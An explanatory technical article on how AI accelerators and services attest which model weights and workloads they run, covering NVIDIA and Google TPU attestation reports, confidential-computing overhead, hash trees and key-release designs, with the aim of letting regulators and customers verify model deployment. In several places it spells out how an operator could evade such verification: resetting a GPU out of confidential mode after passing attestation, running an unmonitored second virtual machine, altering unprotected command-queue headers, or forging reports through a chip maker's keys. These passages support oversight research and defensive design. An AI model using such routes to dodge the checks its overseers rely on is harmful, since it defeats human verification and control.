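# Hardware attestation of which model weights and workloads run on AI accelerators

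## What attestation is and why anyone would want to certify model weights

Attestation is a way for a computer to report its state to someone who cannot inspect it directly. A protected part of the hardware records what software the machine has started, signs the record with a secret key and sends it to a verifier, who checks the signature and the contents. Phones and cloud services already use it. Since about 2023, people who work on AI governance have asked whether the chips that run AI models could sign similar statements about which model a machine holds, whether anyone has altered it, and what the machine has been training.

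An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as an NVIDIA GPU or a Google TPU. Companies train and run their largest models on thousands of them at a time. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The file can be copied like any other, and anyone who has it and enough accelerators can run the model or train it a little further. Both the extra training and the resulting model are called a fine-tune.

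Developers use extra training to give a model safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes fine-tuning on worked examples that reason about the refusal policy, followed by reinforcement learning (training by reward) on harmless and harmful requests to help the model tell them apart. These safeguards are stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, and more training can remove them. Developers themselves make versions without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists "helpful-only" snapshots, which lack safeguards and other harmlessness training, among the versions it tested for dangerous capabilities. Later in 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners.

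### Why outsiders cannot tell which model is running

Anyone who holds the weights and the training system can therefore remove a model's refusals in private, while everyone outside still believes the published model is in use. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) noted early on that even a well-meaning developer whose model meets some safety requirement cannot guarantee to others that it deployed that model.

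Testing the public product is of limited help. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give three reasons in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Tests through a public website miss private uses, such as a disinformation farm. A dishonest company might recognise the tester by the prompts or the network address and cheat, though they add that recognising a test may be hard. And if a model helps with something dangerous, its behaviour doesn't show whether its safeguards were weak from the start or someone fine-tuned them away.

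Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) applies the worry to people at the top of an AI company, who could demand access to a model without guardrails and use it to seize power. Any fine-tuning run could produce such a model, and technical staff routinely fine-tune models in their research. One remedy Forethought proposes is to fingerprint the weights straight after training, store the fingerprint in several safe places, and check regularly that the weights still match it. But the suspected insider may control the machines that run the check, and an executive who has swapped the model could have the check run on the old file. The fingerprint therefore needs to come from the machine that is running the model, by a route the executive cannot tamper with, which attestation is meant to provide.

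Honest operators also have a reason to use attestation. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that developers could use hardware to prove that a model passed certain safety evaluations, or that they trained it with particular safeguards on the data, without exposing anything sensitive. The stakes are higher between states, because a government may refuse to limit its own AI projects if it cannot check that its rivals are doing the same.

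### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 64 characters long, which changes completely if any bit of the file changes. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. A weight hash is the fingerprint of a weights file.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. The check does not show whose key it was, so the chip's maker issues a certificate, itself a signed message, stating that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip. Without the certificates, Gloria Z (2026) writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, "all we know is that some key signed the hash."

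The chain of vouching begins with a root of trust, which the *roots of trust* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." In practice it is a secret key that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, together with a little code that nobody can rewrite. In *RFC 9334*, the reference architecture for attestation from the internet's main standards body, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain that these components differ from others because the machine generates no evidence about them, so somebody outside, usually the manufacturer, must vouch for them.

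From there the machine builds up a record as it starts. A small program in read-only memory runs first and loads the firmware. The firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system, and applications come last. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and the hash (the measurement) goes into a special register. Software cannot write to this register freely and can only extend it, by the rule

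new value = H(old value ‖ measurement of the next stage)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every stage and on their order. Malicious code that starts late cannot wind the register back to an innocent value, because that would mean running the hash function in reverse. Secure boot is a different feature with a confusingly similar name. A chip with secure boot refuses to start system software that lacks an approved signature, whereas measured boot on its own lets anything start and keeps a record. According to Baker and colleagues, the party that approves the software is normally the chip's vendor, though a verifier might be able to take over that authority.

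All this covers software. Weights are usually loaded later, as data, and the record will not cover them unless a program that is itself in the record hashes them and reports the hash.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) adds isolation. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it, even the operating system's kernel cannot read the TEE's memory, the usual debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce signed proof of the code it is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives the example of a phone that handles biometric login inside a TEE. In data centres the common form is the confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the host manages but sees only in encrypted form. AI work also runs on the accelerator, so the protection has to cover the accelerator and its link to the main processor. NVIDIA's H100 has a TEE on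 the accelerator itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposals, calls it the most relevant current implementation for AI governance, but rates governance-grade use as still needing research and development.

### One remote attestation, step by step

In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Mike Bursell, who directs an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, explains the need for attestation with a simple case. He imagines asking Phil to run a program inside a TEE because he does not trust Phil to leave it alone. Phil says he has done so, but Bursell cannot rely on Phil's word, so the assurance has to come from the chip. A typical attestation exchange runs as follows.

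1. The verifier sends the machine a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The machine gathers its measurements, both those from start-up and any that its software has taken since.
3. The protected hardware signs the measurements together with the nonce, and the machine returns the signed report with the certificates for the signing key. (The next section goes through what a GPU's report contains.)
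4. The verifier follows the certificates back to the manufacturer, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with reference values, a list of known-good results that usually comes from whoever made the hardware or software.
5. The verifier decides what to allow.

The nonce stops an operator from replaying an old report made when the machine was in a better state. Birkholz and colleagues point out that although the signature must be newer than the nonce, the signed values may have been recorded much earlier, at start-up. If somebody has since changed the machine in a way that no measurement captures, the report still passes.

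Attestation improves security only if some decision depends on the result. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, warns that a verifier has no effect on security if it merely logs results where nobody checks them. In one standard use, a manufacturer sends a device the key to an encrypted AI model only after the device passes. It also matters who judges the report. Cohere, which sells access to AI models inside TEEs, lets customers check the code before they send any data. On AMD processors, Cohere's software on the customer's side judges the report. On Intel processors, an Intel service does, so the company whose keys anchor the report also judges it.

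### Four questions

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of computing power are reported truthfully and follow the rules, and checking for large undeclared uses. For weights, it helps to split verification further into four questions that call for different evidence.

Attestation of model weights is meant to establish which weights a machine loaded. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on running models, describes a form of it in which a third party could confirm that a specific model, in a specific trusted execution environment (TEE), produced a given output.

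To check whether anyone has modified the weights, the verifier compares their hash with the hash of an approved version. Any change causes a mismatch, whether it is a harmless update or the removal of all refusals.

A hash of the finished weights file does not show what the operator trained. To establish that, the verifier would need a workload certificate from the training run itself, which is a signed record of the code, weights and data a chip used and what it produced. A chain of these certificates leading from a model back to its parent weights and training data is called a lineage record.

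No number of true certificates establishes completeness, meaning that nothing ran without a record. Gloria Z describes how a verifier can check one confidential virtual machine and find everything in order while the host starts a second one on the same hardware, with a different model and no monitoring. The two are isolated from each other by design, so neither can report on the other. She also calculates how much computation could go unrecorded if a small share of capacity were hidden. With 10,000 accelerators that each perform 10^15 operations a second, one per cent of capacity is 10^17 operations a second, which reaches 10^24 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, uses 10^24 operations as its "strict threshold".

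### When the customer is also the host

Chip makers built these attestation features for cloud customers who distrust the company that runs their rented machine and want proof that the company cannot read or alter their work. Attestation also helps when the owner of the model and the owner of the input data distrust each other, as they may. The cloud provider can use it to show both owners that it cannot see the model or the data.

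That arrangement does not apply to oversight. The operator under examination may own the model, the data and the machine, in which case it does not need to protect the model or data from whoever runs the machine. The party that needs convincing is a verifier with no stake in the machine.

According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, people with privileged access to the host, the network or the data centre should be unable to see a customer's weights or keys. The protection does not cover physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing, power use and similar traces), or a malicious software image from the model's provider. A hospital that rents a model can probably accept those exclusions, but they are central for a regulator, because the provider is the party under suspicion and may have physical access to the data centre. Research prototypes tend to make similar assumptions. *PAL\*M*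 (2026), a system for attesting properties of models, gives the attacker full control of the host but assumes that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works as described.

NVIDIA leaves the host free to switch the machine off. For a customer, that is an outage, but a verifier has to take it more seriously when an operator stops answering. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing from nuclear non-proliferation, where a refusal to cooperate can itself count as a sign of violation.

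Some existing uses of attestation already have to guard against a device's owner. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases, such as mobile phones, the owner must be unable to extract the device's keys. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated a system in which a custodian leases a model to an untrusted borrower, who runs it on the borrower's own machines under metering and an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove. It ran on Intel processors rather than accelerators, and its makers said that slow performance and some hardware attacks stood in the way of real use. The custodian in that system supplied the model and could choose the software that guarded it, whereas a regulator checking a developer supplies neither and has to judge the developer's code as well as trust the hardware it runs on.

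### Four kinds of operator

How much an attestation is worth depends on what the operator controls.

| Operator | What it controls | What a verifier can still lean on |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud tenant | The software and weights inside a rented machine | The cloud company, and the chip maker's keys |
| Cloud company | The host software, the building and the hardware; sometimes the chip's design | The tenant's own checks, and the keys of any outside chip maker |
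| Developer that owns its data centre | The weights, training code, host software, building and hardware | The keys of an outside chip maker |
| State that can direct the chip's maker | All of these, and the power to certify new keys | Nothing inside the machine that the state could not forge |

The tenant is the easiest to check, because the cloud company has its own interests and physical access to the machine. The company may be complicit, so Baker and colleagues propose to sort out blame by requiring cloud companies to report suspicious tenants. A report would implicate the tenant, and a company that stayed silent would draw suspicion to itself.

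When a cloud company runs the machine, the verifier no longer has that neutral host. Customers have been somewhat reassured that the cloud company and the chipmaker were separate firms, which made collusion less likely. The Trusted Computing Group observes that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. In those cases, the same firm runs the machine and vouches for it.

A developer with its own data centre has no tenant monitoring it, and has months of undisturbed physical access to its accelerators. Whether their keys stay secret under those conditions depends on the engineering, and researchers have already broken several trusted execution environments (TEEs).

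A state that can direct the chip's maker could forge attestation reports without breaking the chip's security. Gloria Z writes that whoever can certify a key can in principle produce valid reports of any measurement without possessing the chip. A government that imports its accelerators from a rival has the machines but not the maker's keys, while the maker's home government may be able to obtain both. Gloria Z therefore thinks it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on chip makers from a single country.

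## What today's accelerators sign

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already sign reports that identify the chip and its firmware, but not the AI model that the chip runs. According to NVIDIA's published outline, the GPU measures its firmware as it boots, opens a secure session with its driver on the main processor, and produces a signed set of measurements. NVIDIA leaves much of the detail undocumented, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out a good deal of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by running an H100 and intercepting the data passing between it and its drivers.

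### From a fused key to a signed report

Every H100 leaves the factory with a unique, unchangeable device identity key burned into its fuses. At startup, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of some of its firmware to produce a second key pair, the attestation key. It signs reports with the private half of this pair rather than with the device identity key. Different firmware should therefore produce a different attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the new public key, which links the two keys.

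To check the GPU, a program first collects five certificates. Two come from the GPU. The attestation certificate holds the public attestation key, and the device identity certificate, signed by NVIDIA's provisioning authority, shows that the chip is genuine. The other three, the provisioner, model (meaning chip model) and root certificates, come with NVIDIA's driver. A tampered driver could supply a false root certificate and a false chain built on it, so the program discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy. It then verifies the signatures up the chain and uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether any of the certificates has been revoked.

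The checking program requests the report only after that. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. The program uses those versions to download the matching reference files from another NVIDIA service. It verifies the files' signatures through a second certificate chain, then compares the report's hashes with the values the files allow. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state and give it work.

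NVIDIA supplies the root certificate, the revocation responses and the reference values. A verifier could keep its own copies of some of these, but it would still depend on NVIDIA to issue them honestly.

### A known chip running an unknown model

The 64 records describe firmware and settings, not the model's weights. The weights reach the GPU as ordinary user data, like a training dataset. The sender encrypts them, and the GPU decrypts them and checks that they weren't altered in transit. Any file that arrives as sent would pass this check. Two H100s with the same firmware would therefore return matching measurements even if one ran a company's released model and the other ran a copy trained not to refuse requests.

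The report also covers only one state of the GPU. Confidential computing is a mode that the machine's owner can turn on or off. Gu and colleagues found that the setting can be stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and that a change takes effect at the next reset. An owner could therefore pass an attestation, reset the GPU into ordinary mode, and run any workload without making the earlier report false.

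### Why the GPU depends on the main processor

NVIDIA's GPU protection needs a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, built with either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. All the sensitive code and data start out in that virtual machine. The NVIDIA driver inside it negotiates a master secret with the GPU, and both use the secret to derive session keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys on an H100.

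The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so data must pass through a shared buffer that the host can also read. The driver encrypts or signs what it places there, and the GPU checks and decrypts it. The virtual machine has full authority to configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into the virtual machine can undermine the GPU's protection without attacking the GPU.

The processor signs its own report covering the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the full check on an Intel machine as this report together with the GPU's. The processor's report is more useful than the GPU's for checking weights, because the software it covers can include a program that hashes the weights file.

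In the procedure that Gu and colleagues traced, the program that checks the GPU runs inside the confidential virtual machine. That suits a cloud customer, but an operator under examination chooses what runs in that machine, so a regulator learns very little from the operator's claim that its GPU passed. The regulator would have to check the GPU's signed report itself, or use the processor's report to confirm that the operator ran an approved checking program.

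### What the researchers could see

Gu and colleagues used a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s, assigning one GPU at a time to a virtual machine. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers, so they added logging to the drivers and traced calls towards the GPU. Other parts of the software come only as compiled programs, so they modified the libraries those programs use, including the encryption library, to record when they were called. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, which are more detailed than its white papers but written in broad legal language.

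Gu and colleagues' account is partly inference, because they could not inspect the GPU's firmware or much of CUDA, the NVIDIA software that launches computations and moves weights onto the chip. They could see which keys CUDA fetched but had to infer how it used them, and they rated the security of that path as unknown. They are also not certain which part of the GPU produces the attestation report. NVIDIA named one security processor in a 2023 talk and another in its patents. Gu and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't matter for security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. A cloud customer could reasonably accept that argument, but a foreign government deciding whether to rely on the chip would probably want to know which processor produces the report.

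To test the protection, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole 16-megabyte region through which the host reaches the GPU's control registers, four bytes at a time, for about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, or about 0.02%. Most of those 1,042 fields are not publicly documented, and Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain them.

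The researchers reported all their security findings to NVIDIA. Most of the findings concern the small pieces of data that coordinate work between the processor and the GPU. For instance, the drivers encrypt the contents of commands but leave the headers of the command queue readable. A hostile host can watch activity in the queue, and it might repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing the headers. The duration of some transfers reveals their size. The signals that report the end of a memory wipe are also unprotected. None of the findings gives an attacker a way to forge an attestation report.

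A bank that rents a GPU would worry most about the leaks, but the possible tampering matters more to a verifier, because a program with a clean attestation might issue a command that the GPU never carries out. Gu and colleagues call this a partial loss of integrity and note that the encryption still stops an attacker from rewriting a command's contents.

### From one GPU to a rack

Large models do not fit on a single GPU, so protecting only one chip at a time would leave out most of the systems that a regulator cares about. The first software releases for the H100 let a confidential virtual machine use only one GPU, and Gu and colleagues could not work around this limit on their eight-GPU server.

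NVIDIA then added a mode called Protected PCIe, named after the standard link between a processor and its GPUs. NVIDIA lists eight-GPU H100 servers among the systems the mode supports. The mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not the traffic that GPUs exchange over NVLink, NVIDIA's faster direct connection. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted to preserve performance, according to Gu and colleagues. Someone who could tap the NVLink connections or the switches between them might read or alter the data.

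Blackwell, the GPU generation after the H100, adds the multi-GPU protection that the H100 lacks. Gu and colleagues expected encrypted NVLink to arrive with Blackwell, and in June 2026 Asad and Grunseid published measurements of it on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran models across four and eight GPUs, encrypting the links between processor and GPU and between the GPUs. They assumed the feature was secure and measured only its overhead, so their results are good evidence that it works in practice but don't show how well it resists attack.

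On the B200, confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which normally lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Data going to a GPU in another server has to pass through both servers' host processors instead, and the encrypted path between processor and GPU carries only about 10 gigabytes a second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, so their results can't be extended to a training run on thousands of accelerators, which depends on that traffic. A newer standard, TDISP, would remove the detour by admitting GPUs and network cards directly into the protected environment. Gu and colleagues note that the first supporting pieces entered the Linux kernel in February 2026, but the hardware and driver support was not yet available on the stack that Asad and Grunseid used.

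Confidential mode also disables fine-grained timers and detailed profiling of the programs that run on the GPU, because both could leak protected data. A verifier might have wanted these tools. Without them, monitoring software inside the virtual machine has only coarser signs of what the GPU is doing, such as total throughput.

NVIDIA's later products extend the boundary to whole racks. *Secure AI*, from the server maker Supermicro, advertises confidential computing on the GB300 NVL72, a Blackwell-generation rack that joins 72 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the next architecture, Rubin, as the third generation of the technology. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus, and describes the rack as cryptographically attested. These are product descriptions, not tests. A rack would be easier for a verifier to track than 72 separate chips, but a wider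 boundary does not by itself add the weights to the attestation report.

### Google's TPU 8tx

Google announced the TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max accelerators on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). Google and AMD call the TPU 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, according to *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026). As with NVIDIA's GPUs, the protection starts from the main processor, here an AMD EPYC. AMD's technology checks each TPU's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. In theory, this avoids the shared buffer that the H100 needs.

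The 8tx uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, Google's chip for large-scale training, with a different processor and network around it, according to *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* (Tom's Hardware). The 8t runs alongside Google's own Axion processor. TechRadar notes that Google's list of supported confidential virtual machines includes only AMD and Intel machines, and suggests this is why Google did not use Axion in the 8tx. Whether a TPU can take part in confidential computing therefore depends on the machine around it as well as on the chip.

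Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the 8tx as a system for confidential inference (running a finished model) that also suits small-scale training. For training frontier models, Google instead offers the 8t in groups of 9,600 chips. If Google keeps to this division, its largest training runs will take place on the systems without the confidential feature, which matters for anyone who wants to certify training.

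In mid-November Google Cloud still listed the 8tx as "coming soon", and Tom's Hardware noted that Google had given no specifications, prices or shipping dates. TechRadar adds that key security details have not been published. A verifier would first need to know whether an outsider can get a signed report from the TPU and who certifies the TPU's identity. AMD can vouch for the processor, but Google may be the only company that vouches for the accelerator. Google plans to let selected customers install the 8tx in their own buildings, so it would not always also be the host.

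### What the protection costs

Operators would have a good reason to refuse confidential mode if it slowed their machines down badly. Published measurements of the slowdown vary widely, mostly because of software. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) tested an H100 in *Confidential LLM Inference*. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested the B200, running each workload with confidential computing on and then off, on the same server with the same disks.

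| Test | Hardware | Model and workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, inference | 4–8% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, inference, standard serving software | 34–39% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, inference, patched software, ten combinations of input and output length | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
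| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), inference, 2,048-token answers | About 3% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | The same model and workload | About 1.5% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model, 256-token answers | 14.4% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training a model with 41 billion weights in 16-bit arithmetic | 13% more time |
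| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training the same model in 8-bit arithmetic | 24% more time |

(A token is a word or a piece of one.)

The calculations on the GPU run at almost full speed. The cost comes from communication, and on a single GPU nearly all of it comes from sending commands. Asad and Grunseid found that each batch of work the processor submits takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, because the command travels over an encrypted channel. For each step in which the model produces a new token, this gives

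extra time per step ≈ number of submissions × 12 microseconds

They checked the rule on Qwen3.5-9B, using one B200 and vLLM, a popular serving program. With eight requests at a time, throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. That adds 2.28 milliseconds to each step, which is close to what the rule predicts for the program's roughly 185 submissions. Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a whole step and submitting it at once. In a stripped-down test program, doing this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

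The 34–39% figure for Qwen3-8B has a related cause. Standard serving software normally copies each finished token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread. This and a few smaller patches nearly eliminated the loss on a single GPU. Such patches were not yet standard in the main serving programs when they wrote, so an operator that switched on confidential mode without them could accurately report a loss of a third.

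Encryption between GPUs adds less overhead, but that overhead is harder to remove. On the B200, it reduced direct transfer speed by 11% to 18% and made small writes about four times slower. The effect on a real workload depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. MiniMax-M2.7 slows little on long answers because most of the exchange happens while it processes the prompt, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown and kept 94% of the speed.

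NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says confidential mode runs at 98% of normal performance, which fits the better results in the table. Google claims almost no performance penalty for the TPU 8tx. Both companies are selling the feature, but Asad and Grunseid's figures make NVIDIA's number believable for inference on well-configured software.

Confidential mode slows training more because the GPUs exchange data constantly. Going by the 16-bit results, a rule that required it for training would reduce a developer's computing power by roughly a tenth, and by more in 8-bit arithmetic. Those results come from a single server. The loss could be considerably larger across many servers, since the data would have to take the slower route through the processors.

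## How services tie an attestation to a weights file

Neither the GPU's attestation report nor the main processor's covers the weights, which usually load from disk after the machine has started. Some designers therefore put a hash of the weights in the measured software, along with code that rejects any file that doesn't match. Others encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine whose attestation passes. Both designs rely on the attested software to check or decrypt the weights.

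### Checking each block against a hash tree

Tinfoil, a company that serves open models from inside TEEs, uses a tool called Modelwrap to tie its attestation reports to the weights. This matters to customers because a provider might otherwise quietly serve a compressed version of the model they asked for, and they would have no sure way to tell (Tinfoil, 2026).

Tinfoil's Modelwrap uses a hash tree (also called a Merkle tree) to check each piece of the weights file as the machine reads it. Tinfoil does not rely on checking the developer's signature once before loading the file, because the host controls the disk and could change the file after the check.

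Tinfoil's example is a 140 GB file, cut into blocks of 4 KB, or 4,096 bytes:

140 × 10^9 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 34.2 million blocks

Every block gets its own hash. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so 128 of them fit into one 4 KB block. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, the software builds a tree by packing the hashes into new blocks, hashing those blocks, and repeating until only one block is left.

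| Level | Number of 4 KB blocks | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file | 34,179,688 | The weights |
| 1 | 267,029 | Hashes of the file's blocks |
| 2 | 2,087 | Hashes of the level 1 blocks |
| 3 | 17 | Hashes of the level 2 blocks |
| 4 | 1 | Hashes of the level 3 blocks |

The hash of the single block at level 4 is the root hash. It is 32 bytes long and depends on every bit of the 140 GB. The four levels together occupy about 1.1 GB, which is consistent with the 0.8% storage overhead that Tinfoil measured.

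dm-verity, the part of the Linux kernel that does the checking, sits between the disk and the program that serves the model. A read goes like this:

1. The serving program asks for part of the weights file, and the kernel fetches the 4 KB block from the disk.
2. The kernel hashes the block and compares the result with the block's entry at level 1.
3. It hashes that level 1 block and compares the result with the entry at level 2, then does the same from level 2 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 4.
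4. It hashes the level 4 block and compares the result with the root hash.
5. If all five comparisons succeed, the serving program gets its data. If any fails, the program gets an error.

A full check therefore involves five blocks, or 20 KB, however large the file is. An attacker who changes one weight on the disk would also have to change its hash at level 1, then that block's hash at level 2, and so on up to the root hash, which is not on the disk. The serving program can run unmodified. Android phones have used the same mechanism since 2013 to protect their system software.

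A verifier needs a measurement that covers the settings as well as the root hash, because some settings weaken the check. The kernel documentation lists one option that logs corrupted blocks but still returns them, and another that checks each block only on the first read. Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) fixes the format in the software and derives the remaining parameters from attested values, so the machine never takes them from the disk it is checking.

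### From the root hash to the signed report

The root hash affects the processor's report only indirectly. According to Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture*, the root hash goes into a configuration file, and the hash of that file goes into the kernel command line, a string of settings that the kernel receives at start-up. The processor's measurement covers the command line. Changing one weight would therefore change the root hash, the file's hash, the command line and the measurement.

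The configuration also contains the command that starts the serving program, with the path to a folder named after the root hash. Including this command fixes a limitation of dm-verity, which protects one disk but cannot make the serving program load its model from that disk.

The customer's software checks that the report's signature traces back to the chip maker's root certificate. It then compares the measurement with the one Tinfoil published for that release in a public log, which allows additions but no deletions. According to Tinfoil's *Model weights*, an open model's root hash depends only on a fixed version of the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights, and on a frozen recipe for packing the files. Anyone can therefore download that version, repeat the packing and compare root hashes.

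Outsiders cannot hash private weights themselves to check them against the attestation. Customers can still confirm that they get the same model every time, but not which model it is. A regulator would need the reference hash from someone who had examined the file, and even then a match would not show that the model is safe.

The checks mostly slow down loading. In a worst-case test, with every block read from a fast disk, loading took about 80% longer with the checks. Inference then ran at full speed because it doesn't involve dm-verity. Each version of a model also has to be packed once, which took Tinfoil 13 minutes and 25 seconds for the 554 GB model Kimi K2.

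Cohere's encrypted Model Vault also uses dm-verity, but to protect the operating system's files. According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, the attestation covers the firmware, kernel, root filesystem, the policy on which containers (packaged programs) may run, and the GPU's firmware and driver. The document doesn't list a separate weight hash. The attestation covers the weights indirectly if they are inside one of the measured images, but if a container fetches them later, the customer depends on that container's code to check them. Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview* says the vault serves open models such as Gemma and Qwen alongside Cohere's own, so a public weight hash would be easy to compare for those models.

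### After the weights reach the GPU

Once the serving program has read the weights, it can change them. It might convert them to lower precision or add an adapter (a small set of extra weights that alters the model's behaviour), both of which honest operators do. The root hash identifies the file that the program read, but only a review of the program and its settings can show whether it ran the model unchanged.

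In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs propose moving the check onto the GPU. They are concerned about the gap between when the main processor checks a file and when the GPU uses it. In their design, the GPU hashes the weights in chunks, builds the hash tree and compares the root with the expected value. GPU memory is about ten times as fast as a main processor's, and they estimate that the change would cut the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. A check that fast could run repeatedly while the model is in use, and one of their sample commands repeats it every 30 seconds.

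The proposal does not yet give a verifier anything to rely on. Spoczynski and Melara say that hardware attestation of the result has to wait for Intel's TDX Connect, which would bring the GPU inside the processor's protected boundary. Until then, the hash is ordinary program output that no hardware key signs. Their sample code for PyTorch, a common AI library, also hashes the file and then reads it from the disk a second time to load the model, so the file could change between the two reads, which is the gap they set out to close.

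Repeated checks are also difficult because serving programs often rearrange or convert weights as they load them, so the bytes in GPU memory no longer match the published file. The verifier would need a second reference hash for the converted form and a reason to trust the conversion.

### Releasing a key only to an approved machine

The other method starts with a weights file that is useless without its key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design in which the model's owner encrypts the weights and a separate key service holds the key. The encrypted file can sit in ordinary cloud storage, and any machine may copy it. To read it, a machine goes through these steps:

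1. The program inside the TEE opens a secure connection to the key service.
2. It creates a temporary key pair and sends the key service an attestation report that includes the public half.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with its list of approved software.
4. If they match, the key service encrypts the weights key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
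5. The program recovers the weights key with the private half, which never leaves the TEE, and decrypts the weights there.

The temporary key stops an attacker from forwarding another machine's report and collecting the key for itself.

A released key shows that an approved program could read the weights, but not that it ran them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program to be a general loader that works with any model, so machines with identical measurements may be running different models. To learn which model a machine holds, a verifier would have to check the key service's log or require the loader to hash what it decrypts. Tinfoil combines the two methods for private weights. Modelwrap derives each decryption key partly from the root hash, so the key for one package does not decrypt another, and the block-by-block check still applies.

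How well the weights are protected depends heavily on where the key service runs. Renting one from the cloud company is easiest, but anyone who takes over the owner's administrator account could edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without any TEE. The cloud company could also bypass the policy. If the owner runs the service on its own machine, the owner has to build the attestation check, and a mistake in it could let a malicious program pass. If the service runs inside the TEE, the key is created there and never leaves. RAND's guidelines for protecting weights against the most capable attackers effectively require this arrangement, but someone still has to build the service and its attestation check correctly, and some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key.

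Everyone involved also has to agree on the loader's code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend opening the source to all parties and using a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same program. Otherwise, the party that compiles it could add a hidden function. If the owner forgets to remove a loader from the approved list after a flaw is found, an attacker can start that old version, pass attestation and exploit the flaw to steal the weights. NVIDIA's reference design gives the release decision to a separate authority, and NVIDIA warns that a compromised administrator there would defeat the protection.

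### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released a proposed common format for these release rules, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. Each manifest identifies a weights file and lists the measurements of approved serving software. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says the manifest "protects the model from the customer." OPAQUE intends it for customers who insist on running a valuable model on their own machines, where the builder has only a contract to protect it.

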